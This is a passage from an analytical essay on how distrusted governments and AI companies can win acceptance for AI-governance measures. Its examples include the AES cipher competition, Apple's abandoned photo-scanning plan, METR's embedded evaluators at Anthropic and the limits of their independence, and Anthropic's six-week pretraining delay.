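How much the episode should reduce trust depends on how likely a government concerned only with security would have been to issue the same designation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that officials would use security powers to punish companies, and that such officials would issue this designation half the time. If officials concerned only with security would issue it 10% of the time, the designation should raise that person's suspicion from 20% to 56%. If they would issue it 30% of the time, suspicion should rise only to 29%. The California ruling supports the lower estimate of how often security-focused officials would issue it, and the appeals court's reasoning supports the higher one.

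This matters for AI safety because the same executive branch would hold many of the powers that safety bills create. A company that expects officials to punish it will want a judge to approve any order to stop a model, as Anthropic's leaked draft required. Other companies may hesitate to tell the government about dangers in their models if they think officials will use the information against them. However, the designation was about what the Pentagon buys and how it can use what it buys. It does not show that officials would misuse a power to block dangerous models. That power would have different legal tests and could have stronger safeguards.

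The government's argument also applies to its own plans for chips. If a supplier's continuing influence over its product is a security risk to the Pentagon, then a chip that needs American certificates is a security risk to any foreign government that buys it.

### New names for the safety institutes

In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of the government institutes that test AI models. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with censorship and excessive regulation.

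Much of the work continued. A few months after the change, the British institute started a fund of more than £15 million for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The American centre kept testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also had to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that it considered burdensome for American companies.

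It is hard to know whether the new names made the institutes more acceptable, because their priorities changed at the same time. The American name probably helped with an administration that associated "safety" with regulation, but it may also have made people who cared about safety more suspicious. DARPA kept the Total Information Awareness programme and renamed it mainly to reassure critics, whereas the institutes' new names also signalled a real change in what their governments wanted.

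### Why support for state control may not save a proposal

Most people want governments to control AI, even though many distrust them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports on a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, all of which showed strong support for regulation. Overall, respondents preferred government to private authority by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 points for safety over innovation. The preference for government came from respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

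In a seven-country survey, people who trusted their government were no more likely to support AI regulation than people who did not. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* had found, in a 2023 American survey, that people with more trust in government were more likely to support regulation. The questions may explain the difference. The seven-country survey asked whether AI requires regulation, and someone who distrusts the government can easily say yes if the alternative is to leave companies alone. The American survey asked about slowing AI development or banning some systems. Trust in government may matter more when people consider specific government actions. This explanation is tentative because the surveys also covered different countries and years.

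In Verasight's June 2026 poll, 49% of Americans said the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety. Only 16% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. When Verasight asked whom they trusted more to judge whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion.

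These answers show that people prefer the government to the companies, which is weak evidence that they trust the government. Verasight did not offer independent experts as a choice in these two questions, but in Anthropic's survey, more than twice as many people trusted such experts as trusted the federal government. A bill that gives officials the final say could therefore lose some of the 49% if its opponents propose an independent body instead.

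Agreement on a principle can also disappear when legislators add details. Verasight found that 80% of respondents would let the federal government block an AI system "found to pose a risk", but the wording leaves out who would make that finding. Legislators would have to specify that, as well as how long an order lasts and what a court can do about it. If each of these three details were acceptable to three quarters of supporters, and objections to one were unrelated to objections to the others, only 34% of respondents would accept the whole bill. Real objections overlap, so the loss would usually be smaller, but support could still fall below a majority without anyone changing their mind about the principle.

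The public also has limited influence over whether a proposal survives. Companies, courts and foreign customers helped to defeat key escrow without needing majority public support. In the 2026 Reagan National Defense Survey, 57% of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS. Those figures may encourage senators to act, but they don't measure whether a data centre in Malaysia will buy a chip that the US government can locate or switch off.

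## What has made proposals from distrusted bodies acceptable

A data centre owner in Malaysia might accept that a location check works but still refuse a chip that the US government could switch off, because the owner does not trust how that government will behave later. Other people doubt a proposer's competence or its motives for making the proposal. Distrusted bodies have tried to answer these doubts by holding open competitions, designing systems that need less trust, letting outsiders check their work and making commitments that require them to give something up. Some have also handed the measure to a new sponsor.

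### The competition for a new cipher

By 1997 NIST had to replace DES because its key was too short. Few cryptographers would have welcomed another secret design after the Clipper chip, so NIST held a public competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It asked for comments on the rules before finalizing them. Every entry had to encrypt 128 bits at a time, work with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and be free for anyone to use. NIST would judge the entries mainly on security, then on qualities such as speed, memory use and simplicity.

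In August 1998 NIST accepted 15 candidate ciphers from 12 countries, published them and invited everyone to attack them. Entrants had a reason to try, since breaking a rival's cipher improved their own chances. At the conference where Deutsche Telekom presented its cipher, Magenta, cryptographers from competing teams found an attack on it. In 1999 NIST cut the field to five. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and the cipher became the standard in 2001. Rijndael had also been the favourite in a questionnaire at the last conference, where 86 people were for it and 10 against.

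The competition removed most of the suspicion of a trapdoor. Rijndael's designers did not work for an agency that breaks codes, and anyone can recalculate the cipher's substitution table from a short published formula. Years of attacks by rivals also gave better evidence of the cipher's strength than five reviewers could give for Skipjack in a few months.

Some doubts survived because the NSA advised NIST on the finalists. If it had secretly known how to break one of them, it would only have had to let that one win. Reviewers can also all miss the same flaw. NIST thought that looking up values in a table, which most Rijndael software did, was safe from attackers who measure how long a computer takes. In 2005 Daniel Bernstein recovered an AES key from a server by timing it. The weakness was in how programs ran the cipher, which the competitors had studied much less than its mathematics.

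A competition justifies trust only in the design that people tried to break. In 2013, after choosing the hash function Keccak in another contest, NIST proposed changing Keccak's security settings to make it faster. Cryptographers objected, and NIST went back to the original settings. The success of AES also did not make NIST's other standards safe, since NIST adopted Dual_EC_DRBG five years later without a contest.

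Public testing can also take years to find a flaw. In 2016, NIST began a competition for post-quantum cryptography, methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One candidate, SIKE, had been under public scrutiny for more than four years when two researchers broke it in 2022 with about an hour of computing on a single processor core.

### Designs that need less trust

If a system is designed so that its proposer cannot misuse it, people don't have to trust the proposer's promise not to. Decentralised contact-tracing apps, for example, did not give the health authority a list of contacts. Such a design is more reliable than a promise because it still works after a change of government and outsiders can inspect it.

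Some systems cannot work unless somebody holds a dangerous power, but designers can divide that power among several holders. Suppose each of three key holders has a 10% chance of agreeing to misuse a system and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request. If all three must approve, the chance of misuse falls to 0.1%, but they block 14% of legitimate requests. If any two can approve, the chance of misuse is 2.8% and they block only 0.7%. These figures assume that the holders decide independently. Clipper's escrow agents might not have done so, because both were in the executive branch.

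In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known child sexual abuse images before uploading the photos to its iCloud storage service. People were bound to ask what else Apple might search for, so it tried to reduce the need for trust. It said the list would contain only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had submitted independently. Apple would be unable to examine any matches until an account had about 30, and a person would then review them.

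Critics replied that a government could order Apple to search for something else, and that Apple could change the list or the threshold in a software update. Apple said it would refuse such orders, but users still had to trust Apple's promise. Researchers also found different images that the matching software treated as identical, which raised doubts about Apple's competence. Apple paused the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

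The principle therefore fails when the proposer can change the design later. It can also shift trust to someone else. People who used a decentralised tracing app had to trust Apple and Google, which controlled the software on their phones, instead of trusting the health ministry with their contacts.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

A company can let outsiders monitor it, though it cannot easily redesign itself so that nobody has to trust it. The evaluators Amodei promised to admit in September 2026 would have access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

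The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and had started by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

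On 5 November, METR published its first results from this kind of access, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

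Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had worked under terms that looked worse when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they had less to reveal. The number of removals is therefore a poor measure of how open a company is.

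METR disagreed with Anthropic in public. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR would probably have left that out if it had only wanted to please Anthropic.

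### Who pays the evaluators and who can remove them

METR relies mainly on donations for funding. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is still not independent. The free computing METR gets is worth millions of dollars, by Gyges's estimate. METR also received $10 million through a programme that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the grant was always intended for METR but admits having no proof. METR has disclosed that some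 of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

Gyges also thinks METR is too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and notes that Anthropic can end the access at any time. Karpf expects evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, because they earn much less for similar work and he has seen the company advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He compares the plan to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's accounting fraud came to light in 2001. Anthropic does not pay METR the large fees that Enron paid Arthur Andersen, so the comparison is stronger on the risk of becoming too close to a client than on money.

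Karpf's other objection is that bank supervisors work only because the government requires them. The two arrangements differ in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | Examiners at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, while Anthropic provides free computing | The regulator, often from compulsory fees on banks |
| Who can end the access | Anthropic | The government |
| What the public sees | METR's conclusions and whatever evidence Anthropic does not remove | Very little, because examination reports are confidential |
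| What the checkers can do about a problem | Report it | Order changes and seek penalties |

Bank examiners are paid by the industry they inspect, but this need not destroy their independence as long as no bank can refuse to pay. Anthropic does not pay METR but can ask it to leave, and that power can influence an evaluator even if nobody makes a threat. In an earlier exercise with several companies, METR let them withdraw quietly and objected to relatively few removals, partly because it needed good relations with them, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges.

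Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition better than the operational one, since it cannot do this work without Anthropic's cooperation. The critics' best objection is that Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier AI company to admit such evaluators, which could remove that power, though it would need to specify who chooses them.

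In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that, as a further safeguard, evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too. Leniency would then be harder to hide. But Anthropic's removals in November limited this safeguard, because readers had to take METR's word for what most of the best evidence showed.

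Even so, outsiders could draw their own conclusions from what remained after the redactions. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. That threshold requires progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Without seeing the unredacted report, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already.

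### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Publishing the evidence is sometimes dangerous. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

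Outsiders could not repeat this work the way Valsorda had repeated Claude's discovery about the elliptic-curve seeds. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the companies' finding was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). That makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the finding to advertise their models.

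The confirmation is less independent than it looks, because the Americans had briefed the centre, and it belongs to GCHQ, which, like the NSA, both protects communications and intercepts them. Official assessments of how serious the weaknesses were also differed. The NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both assessments could be correct if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit, though outsiders can't tell whether that is the case.

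People can respond without knowing much about the weaknesses. The government wants everyone to switch to the post-quantum standards, which came out of NIST's public competition. Someone who distrusts the companies and the NSA can still rely on the years of public attempts to break those standards. The companies are also moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and their willingness to take on that expense suggests they believe their own claim.

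### The delay to Anthropic's next model

Evaluators can report what a company does more easily than why it does it. A company's willingness to give something up is better evidence of its motives. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no safety or security incident had forced it.

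The delay will probably do little to slow AI, and Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

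Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little by waiting because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

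These criticisms are about safety, but the delay's value as a signal depends on how much it cost Anthropic. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the company would put safety before profit, and that a company that would do so would announce a delay like this 60% of the time. If the delay is expensive, a company that puts profit first might announce it only 10% of the time, and the announcement should raise the observer's estimate to 86%. If the delay costs almost nothing, a profit-first company might announce it 50% of the time, and the estimate should rise only to 55%.

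The cost is hard to measure. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors therefore did not seem to expect much harm. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the shares had fallen sharply the week before, and investors may have welcomed a lower risk of accidents. But if a safety announcement raises a company's value, an insincere company also has a reason to make one.

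Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which may be a stronger signal because the company is directly giving up sales. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also pointed out that the company was moving many researchers from capabilities work to safety.

Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start training in November. A company that was short of chips could describe an unavoidable wait as a sacrifice. METR's researchers might be able to check this from inside, but they could not guarantee that Anthropic would make the same choice next time, when a rival might be closer.

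### Changing the sponsor

People who distrust a proposer may accept the same measure from someone else. This is reasonable if the new sponsor answers to different people and can refuse the old one's requests. In 2014, after Snowden's leaks had damaged trust in the US government, the Commerce Department said it would give up its oversight of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, and it did so in October 2016. ICANN kept doing the same technical work, but new rules let representatives of internet users, companies and governments reject its budget and remove its directors. ICANN therefore answered to different people, although it remained a California corporation under American law.

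A distrusted sponsor can also win acceptance by hiding its role while keeping control, as the CIA did with Crypto AG. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, many of which would never have bought one from the CIA. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and rigged its machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the arrangement in 2020. Buyers had accepted the machines because Switzerland's reputation for neutrality hid the connection that should have made them suspicious.

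Renaming a program changes even less. When DARPA renamed Total Information Awareness, the same office kept the same powers. In legislation, a nominal change can be harder to tell from a real one. If a member of Congress had introduced Anthropic's leaked bill unchanged, Anthropic would still have been its author. A committee that questioned Anthropic in public and rewrote the bill would have taken real responsibility for it.

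### Which doubt each remedy answers

A good remedy can fail to win over critics if it addresses a doubt other than theirs. The review of the Skipjack cipher, for example, did little to reassure critics who distrusted the escrow agents.

| Remedy | Competence | Motive | Future misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Strong, if outsiders can test the design | Strong against hidden traps, but not against secret knowledge of an attack | Little effect |
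| A design that needs less trust | Little effect, since a private system may not work | Makes motives matter less | Strong, unless the proposer can change the design |
| Independent checking | Strong, if the checkers have the skill and access | Moderate | Lasts only as long as the access |
| Costly commitment | Little effect | Strong, if the cost is real and visible | Weak, if the proposer can stop |
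| New sponsor | Depends on the new sponsor's skill | Strong, if the new sponsor is independent | Strong, if it can refuse the old one |

Doubts about future misuse are the hardest to answer with evidence, because the misuse has not happened yet. In Singapore, neither the published code nor the government's promise kept contact-tracing data from the police. Passing a law before the launch might have prevented this.

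None of these remedies helps with someone who objects to the measure itself, as Senator Dorgan objected to betting on assassinations.
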